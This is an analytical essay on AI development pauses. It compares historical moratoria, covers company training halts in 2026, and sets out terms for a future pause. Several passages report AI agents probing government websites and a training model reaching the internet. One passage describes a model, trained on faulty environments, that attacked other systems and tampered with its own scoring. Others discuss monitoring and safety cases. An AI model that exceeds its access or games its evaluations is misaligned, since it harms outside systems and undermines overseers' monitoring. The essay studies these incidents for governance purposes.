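One plausible rule is that the work planned for a moratorium gets done when a single body has the task, the money and a deadline. The recombinant DNA and drilling moratoria fit this rule well. The 2014 pause also fits, except that it had no deadline, which may be why it took more than three years. The 2025 pause had one responsible office and precise dates, but its main task took nearly four times as long as allotted. In these cases, money and staff seem to have mattered more than the deadline.

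The opposite rule, that work fails when the pausing party waits for someone else, fits Amazon's pause and the first nuclear halt but does not quite fit the second halt. The United States needed other countries to agree to a test ban, and negotiators still finished the treaty on time. But scientists had already spent twenty years on the hardest technical part, and Clinton's government pushed for the treaty instead of waiting to see what others would do.

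Comparing tasks within one pause gives better evidence, because the country and the technology stay the same. The Swiss research programme produced results, with a budget and an organisation responsible for it. The Swiss law on cultivation was repeatedly delayed, because its content was unsettled and few people supported it. NIH wrote guidelines for the researchers it funded, but Congress failed to pass a law covering the others. The Interior Department issued its drilling rules within months, but Congress passed no comparable law on drilling safety. In 2012, the former members of the bipartisan commission that had investigated the spill gave Congress a D for its response.

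Gain-of-function research has the same gap. As Epstein explains, extending the 2024 policy to private laboratories would require new regulations under existing powers or new legislation. Earlier policies also excluded privately funded research. The July 2026 policy still focuses on federal money, but institutions that receive federal money must also report risky work they do with other funds. So in every American case except the 1992 pause, which Congress itself started, the measures that depended on Congress lagged behind those that did not.

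These comparisons also have a weakness, because a task that needs a vote is usually more controversial than one an agency can finish alone. Giving a legislative task an owner, a budget and a deadline would not remove the disagreement that made it slow.

Of the six pauses in the table that had a planned length, only the drilling pause ended by its planned date. This gives some support to Matthew Barnett's fear of a pause that never ends, although supporters often wanted a long pause. The drilling pause also imposed the largest immediate losses on an industry. The government estimated that it temporarily eliminated 8,000 to 12,000 jobs, and companies challenged it in court within weeks. AI companies would lose far more money, so a pause on scaling seems more likely to end early, as the drilling pause did, than to last for decades like the Swiss one.

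### Why the cases prove less than they seem to

Six cases are too few for statistics, and they aren't a random sample. People who write about pausing AI know about Asilomar because it produced something. A pause that ended quietly without producing anything would be much harder to find. Moratoria on building permits are far more common, so they might eventually provide a fairer sample.

Some of the rules might have come without a pause. The Interior Department had proposed its rule on safety management in 2009, before the Deepwater Horizon explosion. On 24 September 2014, about three weeks before the gain-of-function pause, the White House released a policy on how institutions should oversee research that people could misuse. Epstein points out that the policy continued work begun in 2013 and was not a response to the accidents. The governments that failed to agree on a test ban during almost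 three years without tests signed a partial one in 1963, after they had resumed testing and been frightened by the Cuban missile crisis.

The pauses may still have helped. After the 2014 pause began, researchers who wanted their funding back needed a new policy, which put pressure on officials to finish one. If the research had continued, officials might have let work on the policy stall, though there is no way to test this.

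The adoption of a rule is also weak evidence that safety improved. Recombinant DNA proved less dangerous than many scientists had feared, and NIH relaxed its guidelines over the following years. The Asilomar rules may have contributed to the good safety record, but it would probably have been fairly good without them. Drilling rules are easier to defend because a blowout had just shown how much damage one could do, but large blowouts are too rare for a few years without one to be strong evidence that the rules work.

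The commercial stakes were also lower in most cases. When Berg's letter appeared, there were no biotechnology companies using recombinant DNA yet. Amazon gave up a small product. Most of the virologists depended on public grants, and Swiss farmers mostly did not want the crops. Drilling is the closest commercial match to AI, but a company that pauses drilling can still sell the oil later, while an AI company that waits might lose its customers to a competitor.

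### Where AI differs most

The largest difference between these moratoria and an AI pause is how many independent parties have to stop. Berg's letter went to a small field in which many people knew one another, and NIH could withhold money from American researchers who ignored its guidelines. The government could also withhold money from gain-of-function research. Nobody has that power over AI, because private investors and the companies' own revenue pay for most of the work. Amazon could stop selling face recognition to police without anyone else's agreement, but other companies kept selling it.

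A pause between the United States and China would therefore resemble the nuclear halts more than Asilomar. In 1958 only three governments had to agree. A fourth, France, tested its first bomb in February 1960, which gave the Soviet government a complaint it could use against the Western side. More newcomers could appear in AI, because training a model takes less time and money than building a bomb.

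How long an agreement can last depends partly on how easily the work can be hidden. Oil rigs and fields of GM maize are hard to hide, but virus research may be concealed even from the agency that funds it. When NIH suspended 40 projects in July 2025, critics complained that many involved low-risk bacteria and fungi and hardly any involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a biologist who has campaigned against gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that NIH's own virology staff had failed to report the dangerous projects.

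States can hide much larger violations. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the Asilomar meeting took place a month before a treaty banning biological weapons came into effect. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining it. AI falls between these examples, since large training runs are hard to hide but research on better algorithms is easier to hide. Inspectors would have the same problem the Geneva negotiators had with underground explosions, because the smallest violations are the hardest to detect.

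Delays are more serious when a technology advances quickly. The Swiss took seven years to finish a research programme, but this hardly mattered to public safety because nobody was growing the crops and plant breeding changes slowly. Officials took 38 months to write the gain-of-function policy. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months, 38 months is nine and a half doublings, or a roughly 700-fold increase. A pause that fully stopped progress would prevent that, but one with loopholes would not. Even the 15 months that the Trump administration needed for its new virus policy would allow a 13-fold increase.

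The speed of AI progress also makes it harder to finish a task late. NIH could publish its guidelines 16 months after Asilomar because researchers already had temporary rules to follow and new techniques arrived gradually. The drilling companies could wait another four months for a permit because the oil would still be there. If a pause on AI scaling ended before its rules were ready, officials would soon be writing rules for models that were no longer the most advanced.

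## What AI developers and governments did with the time since 2023

AI developers did not pause in 2023, so the years since show how much of the open letter's list people get through without a pause. By late 2026, companies and governments had started on most of the list but completed none of it. Completion is a matter of judgement, here and in the verdicts below, because the signatories wanted "robust" funding and "capable" authorities but gave no amounts or dates.

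| Demand in 2023 | Verdict | Situation in late 2026 | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Not done | Laboratories kept training stronger models | – |
| Safety protocols written jointly by laboratories and outside experts | Partly done | Each leading company has its own policy | Anthropic's 2023 policy, which competitors copied, and later laws |
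| Systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt" | Not done | OpenAI released Astra after inconclusive tests | – |
| Research on making existing systems more reliable | Partly done | Much more alignment research, but alongside stronger models | Faults in new models, then the incidents of 2026 |
| Regulatory authorities | Partly done | The EU can fine developers; British and American testing bodies cannot demand a model | ChatGPT and the models that followed |
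| Tracking of capable systems and computing power | Partly done | Developers must notify the EU of their largest models; the American reporting rule ended in 2025 | ChatGPT; an election ended the American rule |
| Provenance and watermarking | Partly done | China and the EU require labels on AI-generated content | Better image and video generators |
| Auditors and certifiers | Partly done | A few nonprofits and state institutes test models, mostly by invitation | New models, then the Hugging Face attack |
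| Liability for harm | Partly done | New EU product liability rules cover software from December 2026; the EU dropped a separate bill on AI | A European reform that began in 2022 |
| Public funding for safety research | Partly done | Britain funds an institute and some grants | New models |
| Institutions to cope with economic and political disruption | Not done | Mostly studies and advisory groups | – |

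A six-month pause that began with the letter would have ended on 22 September 2023. Of the new policies, laws and public bodies in the table, only Anthropic's safety policy and the taskforce that became Britain's institute existed by then. People might have worked faster during a pause, but legislators would have had to work about one and a half times as fast as California did on SB 53 to pass a law before it ended.

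Companies only partly met the signatories' call for shared protocols, because each wrote its own and could change it. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level. By then it had set broad thresholds for the fourth level, but had not defined the detailed warning tests it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated".

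Outside testing has gone better. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, found two previously unknown security flaws in one of OpenAI's agents. This testing is close to the independent expertise that the signatories wanted, except that OpenAI took part voluntarily.

### What prompted each step

Few of these steps can be traced to the letter. The clearest example is from April 2023, when European legislators working on the AI Act wrote that they agreed with the letter's core message and wanted rules for very powerful AI. Britain's government had announced its taskforce in mid-March, before the letter came out. The legislators and the signatories were probably both responding to ChatGPT, which, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, alerted regulators to a danger Amodei had worried about for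 years.

Incidents have produced faster results than anything else. Within about four months of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI agreed to let in outside assessors, the leaders of the main American laboratories signed the White House accord, and California sued OpenAI. These steps were fast partly because none of them needed a new law.

The American election of 2024 had the opposite effect, because the new president, Donald Trump, revoked the order that made developers report their largest training runs. In August 2026, Americans were still arguing about whether to have an AI regulator. David Sacks, whom Trump chose as his AI adviser after the election, said Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety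 regulation.

Opponents of a pause point out that governance work can start without one. But without a pause, people did this work in bursts after something frightened them, and an election could undo it.

### The company pauses of 2026

Companies had occasionally held models back before. Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 but delayed its release for further safety tests. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race that Amodei had hoped not to trigger began anyway.

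In 2026, companies began to stop parts of model development. The main accounts are OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and press reports of later announcements. "Training environments" are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks during reinforcement learning.

| Company and dates | What stopped | What went on | Stated purpose | Work done | Condition for resuming |
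|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April to early summer | Most new product features; for about a month, changes to training environments | Training, with fewer researchers | Better security and fewer faulty practice tasks | About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy; staff rebuilt the checks on environments | Exit criteria for each team; a new review for each repaired environment |
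| OpenAI, July to 28 August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, until 28 August | Smaller runs and evaluations, other research, customer products | Keep monitoring, alignment and security ahead of the models | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | A stricter security standard; more evidence of alignment for the largest run |
| Anthropic, around August, for several weeks | Higher-risk training environments; outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Other reinforcement learning | Real-time monitoring and stronger isolation | Both of these, plus rules for outside testers | Monitoring in place; for some environments, a manual review |
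| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Work on less capable models | Confirm a repair and look for other weaknesses | Further testing and repairs; no internet access during frontier training | A verified repair and more testing |
| Anthropic, November to at least January 2027 | The start of one pretraining run | Smaller-scale work | A "higher standard of safety" | More staff on security; over 18,000 security issues fixed | Anthropic's satisfaction with its own progress |
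| Anthropic, trial announced 30 November | Use of each new, more advanced model to build its successors, for 14 days | Security and safety research with the new model | Prevent a new model from immediately improving the next one | None named | 14 days pass |

The length of OpenAI's halt is uncertain because reports date the incident behind it differently. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which would make the halt 29 days long. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* gives 20 September, which fits OpenAI's count of 11 days, quoted by ANI. But OpenAI at first stopped only the affected training run. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, puts the decision to widen the halt on Friday 25 September, so the other work may have stopped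 for only about six days.

Condon also links that decision to OpenAI's disclosure a few hours earlier that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites over the summer. OpenAI's report names only the training incident. Both may have contributed to the decision.

None of these pauses stopped all work, and at least one company kept expanding its computing power. OpenAI's newsletter about the August slowdown, *Pacing our model development*, also announced that the company had joined a project in Ohio to build about 8 gigawatts of AI infrastructure. A pause on training adds to the overhang if such projects continue.

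### What the companies did with the time

AI developers mostly worked on their own security and monitoring. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. If the monitoring system raises its most serious alarm, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. Otherwise, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It will keep using this extra computing power long after the pause, which makes the change more convincing than a one-off repair.

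Anthropic's freeze in April is the best evidence that stopping can itself improve the work. By spring, the company was producing training environments faster than its staff and software could check them. During the freeze, the people who built the environments tested and repaired them while others rebuilt the checks. They found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, including broken tasks and tasks that rewarded cheating. Even if the company had paid for more reviewers, the backlog would have kept growing as long as production outpaced review.

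Anthropic also tested whether such faults matter. It trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model attacked other companies' systems and tampered with the scoring of its own work. Anthropic's released models behaved much better in the same simulations. These results make it more plausible that, as Amodei has said, faulty environments contributed to the summer incidents, though an AI system simulated all the consequences of the model's actions.

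OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, after announcing new controls to keep risky work off the internet, but a model in training reached the internet 23 days later. IANS quotes OpenAI as admitting that its safety case (the documented argument that the work was safe) had assumed this could not happen. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents search its defences for other weaknesses, and they found previously unknown flaws, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The summer pause had therefore left important work unfinished, and OpenAI needed the second pause, or at least the second scare, to do it.

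Anthropic's spring effort had a similar gap. It began months before anyone reported the July incidents, and most teams had met its strict exit criteria by early summer. But the company acknowledges in its own account that the work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside testers, where the incidents happened.

### Shared evaluations, rules and coalitions

Evaluations were among the first activities to stop. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations because its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during them, and OpenAI's September halt also covered evaluations. A pause after an accident may therefore begin by suspending model tests, even if people hoped to use the pause for testing.

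One pause did lead to new evaluations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks, which staff had been using on a small scale. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to design better tests, though these were the company's own tests for its own models.

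Anthropic came closest to writing shared rules. It requires every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, testers isolate the model from the internet, check the isolation before each evaluation, tell the model what is out of bounds, and monitor it as it works. Testers who work for several companies might also follow these practices at the others. For now, though, the rules are only Anthropic's conditions for access, and it can change them.

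Outsiders also gained in smaller ways. OpenAI published details of the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic used them to build some of its simulations. During the September halt, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on, and Brotli's maintainers released a corrected version. These steps helped, but they did not create a common test that several companies have agreed to pass.

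In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation. This would extend to competitors a practice OpenAI had just adopted. The amendment is sensible and is the clearest link between a company pause and a proposed law, but OpenAI could have asked for it without pausing.

The companies tried to start a coalition only after the September halt was over. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI called for shared standards, complaining that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards. OpenAI said the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal gives governments no specific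 role and does not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

The federal government did not treat the halts as time to prepare. Condon reports that after OpenAI's announcement in September, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But the White House accord followed within days, while OpenAI's training was still suspended. The incidents and the companies' public appeals are a more likely cause than the halt, because the accord was voluntary and officials could have arranged it without OpenAI stopping training.

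### Two readings of the company pauses

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, sees the August pause as a good sign and a possible guide for the future. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that pacing means laboratories give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they must, and that this need not involve a fixed delay. The pauses of 2026 support her in several respects. Companies gave up valuable research time, moved many people, and tied at least some of the work to conditions. OpenAI also told Condon that it expects to pause again.

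Another reading of the same events is that companies repaired their own faults and left public institutions as they were. Their choice of work fits this reading, since better security protects a company from theft and lawsuits. A company that has just attacked outsiders by accident can hardly carry on without it. A shared test or a stronger regulator benefits everyone, including competitors, so no single company has much reason to pay for it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to revise its own safety framework in response to the attack. The company said it intended to involve outside organisations, but it would still write the framework itself.

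The two readings are compatible. The pauses are good evidence that companies will work on security when they pause training, but weak evidence about everything else. They were too short to show whether legislators or regulators would use a pause well. A parliament cannot use a two-week halt in some of one company's training, and nobody had given public bodies any tasks to finish before training resumed. The slow progress on the 2023 list is better evidence of how institutions behave, though it comes from years in which nobody was pausing.

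Axios doubts that even the security work will always get the time it needs, since the length of a pause will depend partly on market pressure. The evidence on that pressure is mixed so far. OpenAI complained of the cost, whereas WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially in the second week after a company's stock-market debut, but investors evidently did not panic. They may have thought six weeks would make little difference, and they would have been right if Lifland's estimate of a few days' net delay is correct.

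Staff may be a more serious constraint. When OpenAI announced its August pause, it had recently lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and a former leader of its AI safety teams. Any replacements would have to learn the work during pauses that last a few weeks.

Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence for Toner's view, because no accident forced it. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Amodei said this himself and promised to extend the delay if the company was not satisfied by January. An extension while competitors are releasing new models would be much stronger evidence than the original six-week delay.

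### How much depends on the companies' own accounts

Outsiders know more about the incidents than about the repairs. Hugging Face noticed that it had been attacked, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own tests. Condon notes that Transluce found signs that agents, apparently OpenAI's, tried and failed to break into a Department of Education website, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. If a repair fails, there is no victim to report it until the next incident.

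Almost everything in the table of pauses therefore comes from the two companies. Anthropic's count of 18,000 security issues does not show how many were serious. Anthropic also did not publish the exit criteria for its reassigned teams, so nobody outside can judge how strict those criteria were. OpenAI decided for itself when its September testing was sufficient.

The main exception is the review by METR and Redwood Research, the two organisations that had tested OpenAI's monitoring system. It ran from 21 July to 11 August, during the first OpenAI pause. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The two researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff, but they had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The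 company could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

OpenAI told them it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. They had not verified this when they published their summary in October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training.

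## Writing the terms of a pause so that the work gets done

OpenAI could resume training before outsiders had checked its repairs because it had never agreed to wait for them. Whoever calls a pause can settle such conditions in writing before it starts. The terms should cover what stops, who does each task and what they report, who pays, who decides that the work is complete, and what happens if it isn't. Fair terms are easier to agree on before the pause because nobody yet knows who will finish late.

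### A model from land-use law

Local governments have decades of practice at using pauses to write new rules. A town that wants to rewrite its building rules often stops issuing permits first, because landowners would otherwise hurry to build under the old rules. The best-known American example is Lake Tahoe, where runoff from new buildings was feeding algae. In 1980 California and Nevada gave a regional planning agency 18 months to set environmental limits and another year to write a plan that met them. The agency missed both deadlines and stopped most building on sensitive land for 32 months while it worked.

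Landowners sued for compensation, and in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that a temporary ban on building does not automatically entitle owners to payment. Courts must weigh the circumstances, including how long the ban lasts. The majority thought a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", but left time limits to state legislatures. It also worried that making governments pay for every delay would push planners into hasty decisions. The ruling is only a rough guide for AI because it concerned land, but a government that paused training would probably have a better defence in court if it could show that it was using the time to write rules.

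The Tahoe agency finally adopted its plan in April 1984. California sued the same day because it considered the plan too weak, a court blocked the plan, and a revised one came only in 1987. If a pause on scaling ends when an agency publishes a rule, a court could block that rule too, so the pause's terms should specify whether a lawsuit against the rule extends the pause.

Washington State limits a local moratorium to six months, or up to a year if the local government has drawn up a work plan for the studies it needs. The government can renew the moratorium for six months at a time, but must hold a public hearing and publish its reasons each time. The longer initial term gives local governments a reason to plan, but the law neither requires them to complete the planned work nor limits the number of renewals. The city of Bainbridge Island kept renewing a moratorium on shoreline building for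 about three years, and the state's supreme court ruled against the city in 2007.

Cities and grid operators have also paused new data centres. Amsterdam stopped approving them for a year in July 2019, then resumed under a policy that limited their locations and power use. Around Dublin, the grid operator in effect stopped offering new connections in 2021. Ireland's energy regulator took until December 2025 to publish a policy that let data centres connect again if they supplied their own generation or storage. Dublin's problem was harder because its grid was short of capacity, but Amsterdam also had a deadline and controlled the permits itself.

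American towns have adopted one-year bans too, including St. Charles, Missouri, in August 2025. A year later Texas paused grid approvals pending an audit. An audit is a usable exit condition because it can be finished, though officials still have to decide what to do about its findings.

### What stops

A pause can cover all frontier development or only the riskiest part. A broad pause is easier to check, but even the simplest version proposed by the AI Futures Project needs more than one rule. It would let companies use their chips only to serve outside customers. A company could still pay another firm to generate training data with the company's model and send it back, or train on records of its customers' conversations, so the project would forbid both.

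A narrow pause is less disruptive and leaves room for safety research, but somebody has to decide what counts as safety research. A critic writing at Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic makes that decision itself during its 14-day waiting period.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack was somewhere in between. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company first stopped its frontier models from doing any research work that involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then assessed each piece of work before letting it resume, and gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to the newly secured systems. This order suits a pause meant for preparation because it gets safety researchers back to work early without leaving a large loophole. However, an outside body should approve the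 exceptions, since a company that wants to keep training has a strong incentive to describe its work as safety research.

### Who does the work, and who pays

In their 23 recommendations for AI policy, Fist and colleagues say who should act. IFP's full report recommends that the US government use its talks with China to develop guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. It also recommends that countries with national AI institutes jointly build the technical capacity for verification. These recommendations are more specific than the 2023 open letter, but "the US government" is still too large to hold to a deadline, so a work plan should name an official for each task.

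If one office is responsible for every task, it is clear whom to blame for a delay. But that office can become a bottleneck, as the White House science office did when it had to write three biosecurity policies with few specialists. Separate owners can work at the same time, though each may have to wait for another. A reasonable compromise is to give each task its own owner and appoint a coordinator whose only job is to find out what is late. Owners should be responsible only for what they can finish themselves, so an agency can promise to draft a bill by March but not that Congress will pass it.

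Public money keeps evaluators independent of the companies, but legislators have to approve it and their successors can take it away. Fees from the companies can arrive sooner, and an agency can collect them and still hire its own examiners, as some bank supervisors do. A monthly fee charged throughout the pause would give the people doing the work a reason to be slow. It would be better to charge a fixed sum at the start and let the agency spend it.

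### What to report, and who judges

In a twelve-month pause, quarterly reports give officials three chances to correct a problem before the end, while monthly reports give them eleven but take staff away from the work. Owners could send one page each month listing filled posts, finished steps and exceptions granted, and write a full report every quarter. They should publish these where possible, but withhold details that would help an attacker, such as weaknesses a company has not yet fixed.

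The terms should also require a record of what each company had planned before the pause. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic said only that it had delayed pretraining "for more than a month" in its October stock-market filing, without the dates it gave in November. If every company had to file its training schedule with a regulator in advance, an inspector could later check whether planned training had been delayed.

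Companies know the most about their own systems, so they can judge quickly whether a repair works, but they also want to resume. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and again before public release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic ever concludes that it cannot build AI safely requires similar trust in the company. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would find out in time.

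A government has the authority to overrule companies but may abuse it. Amodei wants officials to follow a defined procedure when they block a model, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The AI Futures Project worries that a government could use safety judgements to punish a company it dislikes, because nobody could prove the assessor was biased. It suggests giving several outside assessors access to every company and averaging their estimates, using the same weighting of assessors for every company. A company could then gain little by cultivating one friendly assessor, though it could still pressure all of them.

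An ordinary auditor could confirm that tasks such as hiring inspectors are complete. Only the judgement that a system is safe needs technical assessors. Assessing the two separately would let most of the plan proceed while experts argue about safety.

### A date or a condition

A fixed end date is easy to understand and hard to manipulate. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* argues for slowing AI by the calendar on similar grounds, since anyone can see when a company releases a frontier model. The calendar works less well for training, which companies can do in private. A fixed end date also does nothing to get the work finished. A company that dislikes the coming rules can delay them with objections and lawsuits until the pause ends.

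An exit condition ties the end of a pause to the work only if people can tell whether it has been met. In August, OpenAI set one clear condition and one vague one. Many pieces of work stayed paused until staff had moved them to upgraded systems, and an inspector could check each move. The company's largest training run had to wait for "more evidence of alignment", which is too vague to verify.

Conditions will sometimes need changing. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that mature risk management for AI could easily take decades, so companies should adopt rough versions now and keep revising them. He suggests that critics focus less on missing rigour and more on whether companies revise their frameworks often and resolve the open questions they list. This approach is sensible, but a company could revise a condition because it is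 about to fail it. To prevent this, the terms could allow revisions only on dates fixed in advance, before anyone has seen the relevant results.

A pause needs a default for what happens if the work is unfinished on its last day. If training resumes automatically, companies gain by delaying the work. If training stays stopped, anyone who wants AI development to end gains from delay, as supporters of the Swiss moratorium on genetically modified crops did when its law ran late. The better default depends on who controls the unfinished tasks. Training should stay stopped if a company has not secured its systems, because the company can fix that. If an agency has failed to hire anyone, it seems unfair to make companies wait indefinitely.

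The default can also be milder than a full restart. Training could resume below a limit on computing power that rises over time, like the adjustable caps felipecalerof prefers. For a national pause, the best combination is probably an exit condition with a twelve-month limit, after which the legislature could renew the pause for six months at a time by a public vote. The law should also limit the number of renewals, which Washington State does not do.

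### Safety cases as exit conditions

A safety case for a training run starts with a claim, for example that the run will not harm anyone outside the company. The developer then divides the claim into parts, which might be that the model cannot reach the internet, that monitors would notice if it tried, and that staff would stop it in time. Each part needs evidence, such as the results of test attacks on the company's defences. Reviewers look for weak evidence and untested assumptions. OpenAI's safety case in September failed on the first part, that the model could not reach the internet.

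Eight days after that failure, while its most capable models were still on hold, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a full safety case, but the company calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

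The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or public use of a model. They recommend manual checks of training data, tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and a monitoring system that automatically pauses a dangerous run. They also call for thresholds that block progress if a model recognises too many tests.

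The AI Futures Project described advantages of this approach in August. A company that has to show low risk gains from choosing safer methods, even when they are ten times less efficient. It also has a reason to withdraw a misaligned model immediately, which a general slowdown does not require. And a company with a strong case that its risk is low can advance, so more of the time goes to studying capable models.

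The difficulty is deciding how strong a case has to be. The project suggests, as an example, a limit of roughly 1% existential risk per month for each of three companies. If all three ran that risk for 18 months, and the risks were independent, the total would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The public might therefore find a limit that companies could meet far too weak, and a limit strict enough for the public might keep training stopped for decades. Assessors may know how to reach 80% confidence that a model is not deceiving them but have no idea how to reach 99.9%.

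By December the project had decided against using safety cases to set the pace for now. Lifland links to its post "Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now" and prefers limits on the computing power companies use for AI research. In August the project had listed several difficulties with safety-case-based pacing. The method needs competent assessors, whom companies will try to influence. It rewards low risk in the near future, so companies may neglect slower alignment research. If officials ran it badly, it could displace rules that are harder to manipulate.

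These are strong reasons not to make a safety case the only limit on an industry. They are weaker reasons not to require one for a particular run, because a limit on computing power cannot show whether a company has left a route to the internet open. A pause could end for the whole industry once public bodies have finished defined tasks, and a limit on computing power could then apply. Each large run would also need its own safety case, so one company's weak case would not hold up the others.

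### Whether the pause would ever end

Barnett's concern that a pause would never end applies most strongly when the pause can be lifted only after AI is proven safe. He argued in 2023 that a temporary moratorium would probably continue by default, since nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system isn't hiding its intentions. He also argued that the overhang would grow, so ending the pause would look more dangerous each year. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed expiry date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, replied that the risk is low.

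Events in 2026 partly support Grace. The training halts that companies had ended by December lasted weeks, the American president opposes slowing down, and investors would lose enormous sums in a long pause. But those halts were voluntary, whereas a treaty might require every member government to agree before anyone could resume. Some campaigners also want a pause to last until there is a global consensus that AI is safe, and accept that there may never be one.

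Barnett's fear therefore seems misplaced for a pause by a company or by the United States alone, but reasonable for an international one. In either case, exit conditions can reduce the risk if they require tasks that governments can finish, such as hiring inspectors, rather than proof that AI is safe, which may never come. Anyone who wants a permanent ban should ask for one openly, because hiding it in an exit condition would make the next temporary pause harder to trust.

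### A twelve-month pause, worked through

Suppose the United States orders its AI companies to stop improving frontier models for a year. This assumes a willing president and a sound legal basis, neither of which exists now. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that no current statute fits. For instance, the allocation power in the Defense Production Act of 1950 is meant to make factories produce more, and using it to make data centres produce less would be new. A single judge could suspend the order, as one suspended the 2010 deepwater drilling moratorium within weeks.

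The plan below has tasks for evaluations, inspection, legislation and coalitions. The durations come from earlier cases where such cases exist, and the rest are assumptions.

| Task | Owner | Time needed | Finished | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write and check 40 long tests | Government testing institute | 13 weeks to hire and write, 12 to time 40 people, 5 for corrections, 11 for an outside group to repeat the tests | Week 41 | Yes |
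| Inspect every frontier company | A new inspectorate | 39 weeks to hire 200 staff, 11 for the first full inspection | Week 50 | Barely |
| Pass a narrow law | A congressional committee drafts it; Congress votes | About 9 months, as California's SB 53 took from introduction to signature | Month 9 | Possibly |
| Write detailed rules under that law | The inspectorate | 12–24 months after the law passes | Months 21–33 | No |
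| Agree a common safety standard | The companies, with Justice Department approval | 6 months | Month 6 | Yes, if the department helps |
| Agree on inspections with China | State Department | Unknown | Unknown | Very unlikely |

The tests are the easiest part. Timing people on tasks that take them 160 hours would cost about $4 million, including repeats for the 40% that need correcting.

The difficulty with the law is getting enough votes. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if they all supported a bill, they would need four more senators to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote, or 11 more senators and 40 more House members to override a veto. Wiblin thinks narrower measures could pass easily, such as making companies protect their model weights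 from theft before they train anything more powerful. Such a law would itself be a pause, with an exit condition that companies could meet by doing useful work.

The common standard raises mainly legal problems. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that existing protections for joint research, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, cover only part of what companies would need. It also warns about trade secrets, duties to shareholders and private lawsuits. The coordinator could survey voters in the first and eleventh months to see whether public support has grown.

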